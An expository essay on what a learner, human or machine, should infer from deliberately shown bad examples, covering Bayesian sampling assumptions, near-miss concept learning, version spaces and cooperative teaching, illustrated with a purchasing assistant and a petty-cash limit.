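# What a learner should infer from a deliberately shown bad example

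## Why the reason for showing an example matters

People often teach by showing what not to do. A driving instructor points at a badly parked car, or a style guide prints a clumsy sentence above its correction. A *bad example* is a case that breaks the rule, falls outside the concept or goes against the values that someone is teaching. Psychologists have studied what people learn from chosen examples, and computer scientists have built systems that learn from failures. In both fields, the right conclusion depends partly on the example and partly on how the learner came to see it.

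Suppose a company sets up a software assistant to order its office supplies. The company hasn't written down all its purchasing rules, so the assistant has to learn them from past records. One record shows a December order for a $520 desk chair from the company's usual supplier. Someone marked it "rejected" without giving a reason.

If a script pulled that record from the files at random, the assistant learns little more than that this order was unacceptable. The problem could be the price, the month, or the fact that the order was for furniture. The assistant should not read much into the price being just above a round $500, because nobody picked the order for its price.

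The order may have been an honest mistake by an employee who was trying to buy a chair properly. If so, the record is also evidence about good orders. She probably knew roughly what the company buys and how, so most of what she did was probably fine, and an acceptable order likely looks like hers with a small change.

Or perhaps a manager read through a year of rejections and picked this one to make a point. Details that would otherwise be accidental are then clues to that point. A manager who wanted to teach a December spending freeze would more likely have picked a cheap box of pens, because only the month could explain its rejection. A manager who wanted to show that the limit is $500 would pick something very like the chair.

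These explanations can overlap. The manager may well have picked an employee's honest mistake, in which case the assistant has to consider both what the employee was trying to buy and what the manager was trying to show.

Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, tell a similar story about good examples. You are looking for the best coffee in Paris, some way from your own neighbourhood. You see a tourist buy a cup in one café and Véronique, a neighbour, buy one in another. Madeleine, also a neighbour, buys hers in a third, sees you, and nods at the coffee. All three bought coffee, but Madeleine's café is the best bet because she wanted you to notice it. The tourist probably walked in at random, and Véronique may just have been short of time. Madeleine could still have terrible taste, as Shafto, Goodman and Frank concede, so her nod is good evidence but not proof.

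### Bayes' rule, and where the story enters it

The standard tool for this kind of reasoning is Bayes' rule, which tells a learner how far to change its mind on seeing something new. It needs four terms. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for the rule, concept or values that the learner is trying to identify. For the assistant, "nothing over $500", "no furniture" and "no orders in December" are all hypotheses. The *prior* is how probable a hypothesis was before the example arrived; spending limits are common in companies, so that one would start fairly high. The *likelihood* is the probability that this example would have been shown if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is how probable the hypothesis is afterwards. In one line:

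$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis and $d$ is the example. On the right, $P(d \mid h)$ is the likelihood and $P(h)$ is the prior. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis the learner is considering, so the posteriors add up to one. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it gives the example a higher probability than the other hypotheses do.

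The likelihood is the probability that this particular chair order, out of everything the assistant might have seen, would be the one shown. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the order breaks the rule, which is 1 under all three hypotheses above. Calculating the likelihood requires an assumption about how examples are picked, such as whether the script chose the order at random or the manager chose it to make a point.

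Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, complain that research on learning had mostly overlooked this. Many models of how people learn concepts never mention where the examples come from. Bayesian models have to specify how examples are generated, but their builders had almost always assumed a random process. For examples that come from other people, Shafto, Goodman and Frank split the likelihood into two parts. The first is physical, the probability of the result given what the person did. The second, which they call "fundamentally psychological", is the probability that the person would do it, given their goal and the hypothesis. Only this second part changes across the stories about the assistant, since the chair order and its "rejected" mark stay the same.

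How easily someone learns from examples can depend greatly on why those examples were chosen. In 1967 the theorist E. Mark Gold proved that no learner could acquire a sufficiently rich language from examples, although children do. Shafto, Goodman and Frank point out that in his proof an adversary can choose the sentences. Learning is considerably easier when the sentences are chosen at random, and they argue that it is easier still when a knowledgeable person who wants to help chooses them.

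The assistant may infer a $500 limit that the company never had if it assumes that a random record was chosen deliberately. It can also make the opposite mistake, treating a deliberately chosen record as random and missing most of what the manager was trying to tell it.

### Three ways an example can reach the learner

Researchers usually work with three accounts of how examples are chosen. These accounts are idealised, but they cover many cases. Each gives a different formula for the likelihood, which matters once the learner has to work out how broadly a lesson applies.

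In *weak sampling*, someone draws a case at random from everything there is and then labels it. The rule the learner is trying to find determines the label but not which case is drawn. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths imagine a speaker who is thinking of the concept "cat", picks an object in the room at random, which happens to be a desk, and says no. The learner can rule out "desk", "furniture" and "object", but a vast number of other possibilities remain. Learners gain about as little from most bad examples chosen this way.

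In *strong sampling*, the label comes first instead, and someone then draws at random from the cases that fit it. A good example of a cat is drawn only from cats, and a bad example of an order is drawn only from the orders the company rejects. If the company rejects very few kinds of order, any given one of them has a fair chance of being drawn. A learner who knows the example was drawn this way should therefore lean somewhat towards narrow prohibitions. But the order is still drawn at random, without anyone considering what it would teach.

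In *helpful sampling*, also called pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the right hypothesis picks the case that will lead the learner to it. The choice depends on both the true rule and what the learner might confuse it with. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" using three examples. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally probable as random draws from a finite list of even numbers, with repeats allowed. But a beginner who saw the first set would probably conclude that "even number" means "the number 2". A good teacher picks the second because it rules out more wrong answers. The same applies to bad examples. Every rejected order in the files breaks some rule, but only a few would show a newcomer which rule it was.

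Real teachers fall short of this ideal, and the theory allows for it. The model that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths propose has a setting for how hard the teacher tries, which ranges from picking at random among the correct examples to always picking the best one. They consider it fragile to assume a perfect teacher, because she would have to know exactly what the learner already believes and how it reasons. This concern seems especially relevant to the purchasing assistant, because the manager may have picked the chair for colleagues who all know that the company buys furniture every December. To them, the example could only be about the price. The assistant doesn't know about the December purchases, so the example is ambiguous to it.

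### Kinds of bad example

"Bad example" is the broad term, and it covers cases that differ in how they came about. A *negative example* is a case that someone has labelled as not belonging to the concept being learned. The label is all that makes it one: the desk is a negative example of "cat" whether the speaker landed on it by accident or chose it with care. (A *near miss* is a negative example that differs from a good one in a single respect or very few.)

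A *failed attempt* is a demonstration in which the person tried to do the task well but did not succeed. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) see three kinds of information in failed attempts. An attempt shows what not to repeat. It also shows roughly what the person thinks success looks like, so a robot should search near the attempt. When the person tries several times, the spread of the attempts suggests how widely to search.

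A *deliberate failure* is a demonstration that someone performs or selects to show what not to do. The advice to search nearby no longer follows. A tennis coach who acts out a terrible serve may exaggerate it until it looks nothing like a good one. Another coach may keep everything right except the grip. Her serve is close to a good one because she chose to make it so, and a learner needs some reason to think she did. If the manager selected the employee's failed chair order as a warning, it is both a failed attempt and a deliberate failure, so both kinds of inference apply.

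### Why machines learn from failures that people pick

Much of the recent work on this subject concerns machines that learn what people want. A *reward function* is a rule that gives every outcome or action a number for how good it is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand that always produces the intended behaviour. If the purchasing assistant's only rule is that cheaper is better, for example, it will buy chairs that break. Researchers therefore try to have the system learn the reward function from people. A *value learner* does this by inferring what people want from what they do, say or show. Dewey (2011) defined the term in *Learning What to Value* for agents that learn and then pursue an initially unknown set of values, and added that designers have to give the system an idea of what counts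 as evidence about those values. For a bad example, that means giving the system a likelihood, and with it some account of why people show bad examples.

The usual account is that people do roughly what scores well by their own standards. Jeon and colleagues show how widely it applies. Someone who hits a robot's off switch in a panic could have done nothing, so whatever the robot was about to do must have been bad. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody likes them that way. People provide some of this evidence on purpose and the rest unintentionally. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices of this kind. But when someone acts out a mistake as a warning and the system doesn't know it is one, the account leads the system to infer the opposite of what the person meant.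 If a person demonstrates how to drop a tray of glasses, the system would conclude that they like dropping glasses.

The problem matters because bad examples are common. People who learn a task by trial and error produce failures along the way, as *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016) notes, and for some tasks it may be easier to fail on purpose than to succeed. Grollman and Billard give acrobatic helicopter flight and unicycle riding as skills for which good demonstrations are hard to get. Experimenters often pay an expert or learn the skill themselves, and discard their failed attempts. These failures can also be useful. Many reward functions can fit the same preference data, so *Learning from Failures* (2025), which tries to recover the reward functions behind language models, uses failures as additional constraints to rule some of them out.

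OpenAI also chose bad examples carefully for its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. It trains the models towards the document's principles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the examples usually pair a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, often on a hard request near the line between them. OpenAI keeps the examples few and concentrates on the most informative, which is essentially helpful sampling. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply starts on the plan, while the bad one first raises ethical questions for the user to consider. OpenAI also says the document is written primarily for people rather than the model, so whoever picked the pair was presumably thinking of human readers. A model that learned from the same pair would be in the same position as the assistant with the chair.

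### What the learner has to work out

Four questions face a learner with a bad example in front of it, and it makes sense to take them in this order.

1. What is wrong with the example? The tobacco reply differs from the good one in tone, content and order, and only some of that is the fault. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, retells a classic parable about a program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, and the program had learned to detect brightness.

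2. How far does the lesson reach? If the chair was too expensive, the limit might cover chairs, or furniture, or everything the company buys.

3. What does the example say about values? A spending limit could come from thrift, from fear of fraud or from a wish to treat departments equally, and these part ways as soon as an order comes up that the limit does not settle. People care about far more than their actions can show, so a value learner has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem.

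4. How sure can the learner be of the teacher's purpose? OpenAI states what the tobacco pair illustrates: intellectual freedom and not judging the user. The chair order came with no such note. Shafto, Goodman and Frank stress that the strongest inferences need a person who means to communicate, that plenty of actions have no such aim, and that some people mean to deceive. Purpose comes last because it is often the hardest thing to observe, but doubt about it reaches back into the other answers. If the record might have come from a random script after all, the assistant has much less reason to believe in a $500 limit.

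## Finding what makes the example bad

The rejected chair order has a price, a date, a supplier and a category, and any of these could be what was wrong with it. Patrick Winston tackled the same problem with children's building blocks in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). His program learned what an arch is from a few arches and a few things that are almost arches. Forty years later, in *Learning*, a lecture to MIT students, Winston recalled people's surprise that the program learned something definite from each example, when earlier learning programs had needed thousands of examples.

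### How the program learned "arch"

The program first turns a picture into a description of the separate blocks and how they relate, such as which block supports which and which ones touch. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, draw this description as a network, with objects as points and relations as labelled arrows. Two arches that look quite different can have the same network, because it records relative positions and not how the picture looks.

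The teacher first shows an ordinary arch, two upright bricks with a third lying across them, and labels it "arch". The program stores the description as its first model. So far it has no way of telling which parts matter. Each new case then goes through four steps:

1. The program describes the new scene in the same terms as the model.
2. It pairs up the parts, matching upright with upright and top with top.
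3. It goes through the pairs and lists the differences.
4. If the teacher's label conflicts with the model, it changes the model to fit.

Suppose the teacher takes the top brick off the uprights, puts it down beside them and says that this is not an arch. The same three bricks are there, but the two "supports" relations, one for each upright, are gone. Winston counts their loss as a single kind of difference. Nothing else has changed, so the missing support must be the reason this is not an arch. The program changes "supports" in its model to "must support".

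Next the teacher puts the top back and pushes the uprights together. This isn't an arch either. It has everything in the model plus an extra feature, the touching uprights, so the program adds "must not touch".

The learner adds a requirement when a near miss lacks something the model has, and a prohibition when a near miss has something the model lacks. It then rules out any later case that violates either one. The purchasing assistant could learn both this way. If the company accepts an order with a budget code and rejects an otherwise identical one without it, the code is required. If the company rejects an order that differs from an accepted one only in asking for express delivery, express delivery is forbidden.

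Winston's program could not have learned "must not touch" from good arches alone. It recorded only the relations that were present, and the uprights in the first arch stood apart, so its first model contained nothing about touching. Winston points out that good examples always loosen the program's model and near misses always tighten it, so more good arches would not have added the prohibition. When the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top, for example, the program loosens the model by widening "brick" to "prism", its smallest category that includes both. After all these cases, its model of an arch is a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

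### When two things change at once

The program can blame the missing support because nothing else changed. Now suppose a learner has seen only one arch, with a wedge on top. The teacher shows two uprights pushed together with a brick lying across them, and says that it is not an arch. There are two differences, and they leave four possible readings:

| What makes it bad | Uprights touching, wedge on top | Uprights apart, brick on top |
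|---|---|---|
| The touching | not an arch | arch |
| The brick on top | arch | not an arch |
| Either one is enough | not an arch | not an arch |
| Only the two together | arch | arch |

All four readings give the right answer for both cases the learner has seen. They disagree only about the two it hasn't. With $k$ differences there are $2^k$ combinations of old and new features, and the learner knows the answer for two of them. Each of the others could be good or bad, so the number of readings is

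$$2^{\,2^k-2}$$

That gives 1 reading for one difference, 4 for two and 64 for three. A learner can reduce the number by assuming that rules have a simple form. If a rule can only be a list of musts and must-nots, and breaking any one of them is enough to fail, the last row of the table drops out. That leaves $2^k-1$ readings, or 3 for two differences and 7 for three. Only a single difference leaves just one reading, so the method needs a teacher who changes one thing at a time.

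Winston's program handles extra differences by ranking them. Minsky and Papert explain that support and contact should count for more than colour or shape in building with blocks. With that ranking, the program would correctly identify the touching as the fault. But the ranking came from people who already knew what matters in a block structure, and Minsky and Papert warn that another subject might need a different one. If the purchasing assistant ranked price above date, it would pick out the price of the chair even when the problem was a December spending freeze.

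In *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010), McLure, Friedman and Forbus of Northwestern University gave a program the same wedge and brick pair. The program starts by assuming that every difference matters, so it concluded that an arch must have a wedge on top and cannot have both a brick top and touching uprights. When it was later given an arch with a brick on top, it merged the two arches and dropped the mistaken wedge requirement, which no longer held for both.

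The program can also find near misses without anyone arranging the pairs, by searching its memory for a case that is similar to a new one but has the opposite label. McLure and colleagues tested this on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares and the bones of arms and legs, including some deliberate lookalikes. The program trained on 33 sketches and classified the other 11, and the researchers rotated the groups until it had classified every sketch once. It got 79% right using similarity alone and 86% with near misses, a difference of about three sketches. With near misses, it wrongly accepted two cases instead of eight, but wrongly rejected four instead of one because some of its new rules were too strict. A learner that treats every difference in a pair as a reason for the opposite label will tend to reject too many cases, and pairs found by searching memory are more likely to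 have several differences than pairs built by a teacher.

### What the learner assumes about the teacher

The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term *felicity conditions* for the unspoken conventions that people follow in conversation without noticing. For example, people say "the theory" only if they expect the listener to know which theory they mean. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) proposed that lessons have such conventions too. He compared a computer model of learning with data from several thousand students doing subtraction, fractions and simple algebra, and arrived at three conventions. A lesson introduces at most one new piece of a procedure, uses examples that illustrate that piece correctly, and shows all the work, including intermediate results that students will later keep in their heads.

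If a procedure can have any number of either/or branches, a learner who relies on examples can identify it only after seeing every possible example, good and bad. The first convention, that each lesson adds only one branch, leaves the learner with far less to work out.

Pupils can follow these conventions and still go wrong when the examples can be read in two ways. Every subtraction curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. The pupil borrows from the 6, which is both the next column to the left and the leftmost column in the problem. A pupil who concludes that you always borrow from the leftmost column gets all of these problems right, but on 365 − 109 borrows from the 3 and gets 166 instead of 256. Six of the 375 pupils with systematic errors made this mistake. A teacher could rule it out by showing the incorrect working, marked wrong, beside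 the correct working, since the two differ only in which column the pupil borrows from.

The rule "always borrow from the tens column" fits the two-column problems just as well, but VanLehn knew of no pupil who had ever followed it. Pupils evidently find some interpretations more natural than others. A teacher who shares those preferences may not notice that the examples are ambiguous.

Barnwell (2018), in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, built similar conventions into STUDENT, a program that learns concepts from short English sentences. He describes a covenant in which the teacher should avoid misleading coincidences, such as writing the word "RED" in red marker to teach the colour, and the student can assume that a striking feature of an example is there for a reason.

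STUDENT learned "revenge" from four examples. The first was "Mary's harming Sue leads to Sue's harming Mary". Two more good examples with different names led it to accept anyone in either role. It still accepted a case in which Sue harms Mary accidentally, so the teacher gave that case as a bad example. STUDENT then rejected accidental harm for other people too.

Barnwell is stricter than Winston about what counts as a near miss. He requires that exactly one change to the model would make it classify the example correctly, and he applies this to good examples too. STUDENT searches through possible changes, each with a penalty, and stops when the total penalty exceeds a fixed limit. It then learns nothing from the example and reports this to the teacher. The Northwestern program would have attributed the example's failure to all the differences.

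This caution doesn't protect STUDENT from a careless teacher. If STUDENT's first example of self-harm is "Mary harms Mary", it correctly requires the two people to be the same. But it would draw the same conclusion if a teacher carelessly used that sentence to teach "harm" in general. Barnwell accepts that the program will probably build a wrong model if the teacher breaks the covenant.

It is less clear how much people depend on these conventions. In *Felicity Conditions for Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1988) tested the rule that each lesson should introduce only one new piece, using 15 children who were learning long multiplication with a tutor. Eight of them learned to multiply by numbers like 50 in one lesson and by numbers like 45 in another. The other seven learned both methods in the same lesson. VanLehn counted each child's errors and questions as a share of the opportunities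 for them, and expected the second group to be more confused.

During the teaching, the rates were 9.0% and 11.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harder problems that combined the two methods, such as multiplying by 406, the children who had followed the convention mixed up the methods at 38% of the opportunities, against 10% for the others. VanLehn suggests that they had got into the habit of repeating whatever method worked on the previous problem, a habit that had always worked during the separate lessons.

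He also suggests that breaking the rule did so little harm because the tutor corrected mistakes immediately and always signalled when something new was coming. The groups were small and the children varied a lot, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Results might also differ in a classroom. Because the lessons taught correct methods, they are only indirect evidence about bad examples. Still, a plain statement may partly replace a carefully built example. If the manager had written "over the limit" on the chair order, the assistant would not have needed a cheaper but otherwise identical chair for comparison.

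### Keeping every reading open

A learner can also avoid guessing by keeping every interpretation that still fits the examples. Winston's program keeps only one model and commits to every change, so a wrong guess affects everything that follows. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could send it "irreparably off the track". *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* (Young, Plotkin and Linz, 1977) replaces the single model with two bounds. The lower bound covers what the learner already knows to be in the concept, and the upper bound is the most general version of the concept that is still possible. Good examples raise the lower bound and bad examples bring down the upper one.

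*The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) illustrates this with contact between two blocks. The program has a small tree of possibilities. The top node, "any relation", divides into "separate" and "touching", and "touching" divides into "marries" and "abuts", two ways for blocks to touch. If the top and an upright marry in the first arch, the lower bound is then "marries" and the upper bound is still "any relation".

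Now the teacher shows a case in which they abut. It falls between the bounds, so the program can't classify it without the teacher's answer. If the teacher says it is an arch, the lower bound rises to "touching", which covers both kinds of contact. If the teacher says it isn't, the upper bound drops to "marries" and the two bounds meet. The near miss then also rules out "separate", which the program never saw, because no category in the tree includes "marries" and "separate" but leaves out "abuts".

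Young and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result. But the program never has to undo a step if the teacher gives all the good examples before the bad ones, so a teacher with this kind of learner has reason to save the near misses for last.

Tom Mitchell's *version space* extends the idea to cases that can have several upper or lower bounds. VanLehn (1989) explains in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* that the version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples so far. The learner can store just the most general ones, called G, and the most specific ones, called S, because all the others lie between them.

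When a member of G wrongly accepts a bad example, the learner replaces that member with every narrower version that rejects the example and is as general as possible. In the wedge and brick case, G starts with "anything at all". After the near miss, the learner replaces this with two hypotheses, "the uprights are apart" and "there is a wedge on top". S still contains the combination of both, so all three simple readings remain possible. If the teacher then shows a good arch with a brick on top, only "the uprights are apart" is left.

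Sometimes a learner has to add several conditions at once to exclude a bad example. In a small case that VanLehn works through, the good example is a red block on a table, and the most general hypothesis is "something red". The bad example is a red block on a green block, which is on a table. Adding only "it is on something" or only "there is a table" doesn't exclude the bad example. The learner has to add both and link them to get "something red that is on a table".

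Keeping every reading can take a lot of computing. VanLehn's program, Sierra, often had between 30 and 150 conditions it could add, and a few bad examples could take it 30 hours or more. A faster way of checking candidates cut this to a minute or two, although the number of combinations still grows exponentially. Wrong labels are another difficulty. Bundy warns users that if the program detects contradictory evidence, it will try to remake an earlier choice "and then collapse in a heap".

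The version space is also the same regardless of why someone showed the example. The price limit, the furniture ban and the December freeze all remain possible after the chair order, whether the manager chose that order or a script picked it at random.

### Faults the learner cannot describe

A learner can't find a fault by comparing examples if its descriptions of them leave that fault out. If the purchasing records have no dates, the assistant can't discover a December freeze, however many rejected orders it sees. It may well settle on some other difference, as the program in the tank parable did with brightness. The user of Bundy's program has to supply the trees of possible relations before learning starts, and so decides in advance what could matter. McLure and colleagues had software produce many of the descriptions from sketches, partly to make it harder for researchers to tailor them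 to the answer.

People may also learn better when they put things into words. Winston tells his students about an experiment by the psychologist Michelene Chi with eight people learning elementary physics. The four who did best made about 35 explanatory remarks to themselves, and the other four made about 10. He admits that this doesn't show whether getting people to talk to themselves more would improve their scores.

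A description can also include the fault but be too coarse. Barnwell gives STUDENT "John throws Mary" as an example of physical activity, and "John throws Mary under the bus" as a bad example, because the phrase usually means betrayal. STUDENT sorts phrases like "under the bus" by their preposition, so it forbids every phrase that begins with "under" and rejects "John throws Mary under the stars". The teacher had changed only one thing and labelled it correctly, but the program couldn't distinguish the idiom from other phrases with the same preposition.

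Winston's arch program has a similar limitation. Minsky and Papert imagine a child building arches for a toy car to drive through. The child finds out without a teacher that the uprights must not touch, because the car gets stuck when they do. The program learns the same rule but does not represent the opening, as Minsky and Papert acknowledge. If someone stood a loose brick between the uprights without touching either one, the structure would still meet every condition the program had learned, but the car could not get through.

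## Working out how far the lesson reaches

Even after working out that the chair was rejected for its price, an assistant doesn't know how much it may spend. An order for 520 dollars would break a limit of 500 dollars or one of 50. With only one example, the assistant has to judge by how likely a teacher would be to show this particular order under each limit.

Suppose the assistant may spend up to $k$ dollars of petty cash without asking. Purchases cost a whole number of dollars from 1 to 10, and $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The assistant sees a purchase of 4 dollars, marked as a mistake because the buyer should have asked first. Any limit of 4 or more would have allowed that purchase, so the limit must be 1, 2 or 3. The probability the assistant should give each of these limits depends on how the purchase was chosen as an example.

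### Three likelihoods for one bad example

Let $n$ be the number of possible cases and $|h|$ the number that hypothesis $h$ allows. Here $n$ is 10 and $|h|$ is simply the limit $k$. For a bad example $d$, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, compare three likelihoods:

$$P_{\text{weak}}(d \mid h) = \text{constant}$$

$$P_{\text{strong}}(d \mid h) = \frac{1}{n-|h|}$$

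$$P_{\text{helpful}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

All three apply only if $h$ forbids $d$. If $h$ allows it, the likelihood is zero.

Under weak sampling, the chance of picking 4 is 1/10 whatever the limit is, so the example doesn't favour any of the three remaining limits. The learner's belief in each is 0.33.

Under strong sampling, the draw is from the bad purchases alone. Nine purchases are bad if the limit is 1, eight if it is 2 and seven if it is 3. The chance of drawing 4 is therefore 1/9 (0.111), 1/8 (0.125) or 1/7 (0.143). Dividing each by their sum, 0.379, gives beliefs of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38. The assistant leans slightly towards the highest limit because it leaves the fewest bad purchases to draw from.

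Under helpful sampling, a manager who knows the limit has decided to show a bad purchase, and she expects the assistant to reason like the weak-sampling learner. A bad purchase of $d$ dollars would leave $d-1$ possible limits, so the assistant would assign the true one a probability of $1/(d-1)$. That probability would be only 1/9 after a purchase of 10 dollars, but 1/3 after a purchase of 4 dollars.

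The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly she prefers the better examples. At $\alpha = 1$ she picks each one in proportion to the belief it would produce. To find the chance that she shows 4, the assistant divides 1/3 by the total for all the bad purchases she could have shown:

| Limit | Total for all bad purchases | Chance of showing 4 | Belief after seeing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 = 2.829 | 0.118 | 0.21 |
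| 2 | 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 = 1.829 | 0.182 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/3 + … + 1/9 = 1.329 | 0.251 | 0.46 |

If the limit were 1, the manager could have shown a purchase of 2, which would have left no doubt about the limit. Her choice of 4 is therefore evidence against a limit of 1.

At $\alpha = 4$ she raises each of those beliefs to the fourth power before comparing them, so 1/2 becomes 1/16 and 1/3 becomes 1/81. Her chances of showing 4 are now 0.011, 0.151 and 0.635 for limits of 1, 2 and 3, and the assistant's beliefs in those limits become 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, she comes to show only the cheapest bad purchase, so seeing a purchase of 4 makes the assistant certain that the limit is 3. At $\alpha = 0$ she picks at random among the bad purchases, which is strong sampling again. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for every result in *A rational account of pedagogical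 reasoning*.

### When each side allows for the other

The manager in this calculation expected a naive learner, but the assistant has just reasoned about her choice. If she realises this, she should choose with the cleverer assistant in mind, and the assistant should allow for that as well. Shafto and colleagues write the problem as two equations, each of which needs the answer to the other:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

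$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

They solve the equations by repeated substitution. They start with a simple guess about the teacher, such as that the teacher chooses examples at random, and work out what a learner would conclude. They then work out what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. The result is called a *fixed point*. Shafto and colleagues point out that people may reach similar conclusions without going through these steps in their heads.

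Suppose, for example, that the limit is either 2 or 3, and the manager can show a bad purchase of 3 or of 4. If the limit is 3, she has to show 4, because 3 is allowed. If it is 2, she can show either. A naive assistant that sees 4 gives each limit a probability of 1/2, but one that sees 3 is certain the limit is 2. At $\alpha = 1$, a manager with a limit of 2 would therefore show 4 only a third of the time. An assistant that knows this and sees 4 gives the limit of 3 a probability of 3/4. Further rounds raise this to 5/6, then 7/8, and so on towards 1. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, explain that the learner concludes the teacher must mean the hypothesis with only one possible example, because for the other she would have chosen the clearer example. They also prove that the process converges for any finite table of examples and hypotheses.

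With all nine limits, belief in a limit of 3 goes from 0.46 after the first round to 0.53 after the second and 0.58 after the third, and it too will approach 1. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) studied tables with as many examples as hypotheses, all equally probable at the start, and set $\alpha$ to 1. They proved that teacher and learner end up understanding each other perfectly if and only if the table can be rearranged into a triangle. The petty cash table is already a triangle, because a bad purchase of 2 fits one limit, a bad purchase of 3 fits two, and so on up to 10, which fits all nine. So a mild preference for better examples is enough if both sides follow the reasoning all the way, and the manager doesn't have to pick the best example every time.

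The equations can also have several solutions. Suppose the company bans either furniture or December orders, and the manager can show a rejected December chair or a rejected December desk. Both orders are bad under both rules. The manager and the assistant could satisfy the equations by treating the chair as a code for "no furniture" and the desk as a code for "no December orders", but the opposite code would work just as well. Without a prior agreement, the assistant can't know which code is in use. Starting the substitution from random choice avoids the problem because it leaves each rule with a probability of a half. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when bad examples are possible and from strong sampling when they are not.

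Many models stop after a round or two. Voorspoels and colleagues use one round, starting from a strong-sampling learner, which in effect assumes that people think only one step ahead about each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, warn that these shortcuts are often far from the full solution and more sensitive to mistakes about the other person.

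### What a bad example permits

A purchase that the manager chose as a bad example marks a boundary. The assistant learns that 4 is too much, and it also has some reason to think that 3 is fine, since otherwise she would probably have shown something cheaper. How strong that reason is depends on how carefully she chose:

| | Chance that 2 dollars is allowed | Chance that 3 dollars is allowed |
|---|---|---|
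| Before any example | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Weak sampling | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Strong sampling | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Helpful, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Helpful, $\alpha = 4$ | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The first row matters because any bad example eliminates some hypotheses that allow milder cases. Here, the purchase of 4 rules out the six highest limits, all of which would have allowed a purchase of 3. At $\alpha = 1$ the assistant is more willing to spend 3 dollars than it would be after a random record, but much less willing than before it saw anything. Its willingness recovers fully only if the teacher chooses examples very carefully. In general, according to Voorspoels and colleagues, a bad example makes a milder case more acceptable overall only if the surviving hypotheses that allow that case gain more belief than the eliminated ones lose.

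That condition is easier to meet when the bad example is extreme. Suppose the manager shows a purchase of 10 dollars instead. Every limit from 1 to 9 forbids it, so a weak-sampling learner learns nothing. But a manager with a low limit had much better examples available, so for a learner who assumes the example was chosen to teach, the chance that 9 dollars is allowed rises from 0.11 to 0.41 at $\alpha = 1$.

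Voorspoels and colleagues simulate a similar case in which a learner hears that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain and wonders whether Nirvana's does too. The effect might belong to Mozart's music alone, to classical music, to all music or to all sounds. The probability that Nirvana's music has it starts at about one half. The learner then hears that the sound of a falling rock does not produce alpha waves, which rules out "all sounds". Under weak sampling, the probability for Nirvana drops to 0.43. Under helpful sampling it rises to 0.70, because someone who wanted to say that only classical music has the effect would have mentioned Metallica, so the choice of a falling rock suggests that all music has it.

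Good examples shift the learner's beliefs the other way. If the manager shows a purchase of 4 and marks it as fine, the limit could be anything from 4 to 9. A limit of 4 allows four purchases, so a random draw from the good ones has a 1/4 chance of producing this example, compared with 1/9 if the limit is 9. Belief in a limit of exactly 4 is 0.17 under weak sampling, 0.25 under strong sampling and 0.31 under one round of helpful sampling among good purchases. A chosen good example therefore favours the hypotheses that allow least, and is some evidence that anything beyond it is forbidden.

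People seem to infer that an action the rules don't mention is allowed when the rules are all bans, and forbidden when they are all permissions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm whose rule book for mice had only two rules. When each rule banned a barn, people rated the permissibility of visiting a third barn at 5.74 out of 6, compared with 1.93 when each rule allowed a barn.

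The same reasoning applies to the kinds of purchase that a rule covers. Suppose the assistant knows the price limit, but not whether it applies to chairs, to all furniture or to everything. The manager could show an overpriced chair, table or laptop. She would have to show the chair if the limit covered only chairs, but the laptop would be the clearest choice if it covered everything. If the assistant starts out considering the three rules equally likely and the manager shows a chair, one round of helpful sampling gives probabilities of 0.63 for "chairs only", 0.25 for "all furniture" and 0.11 for "everything".

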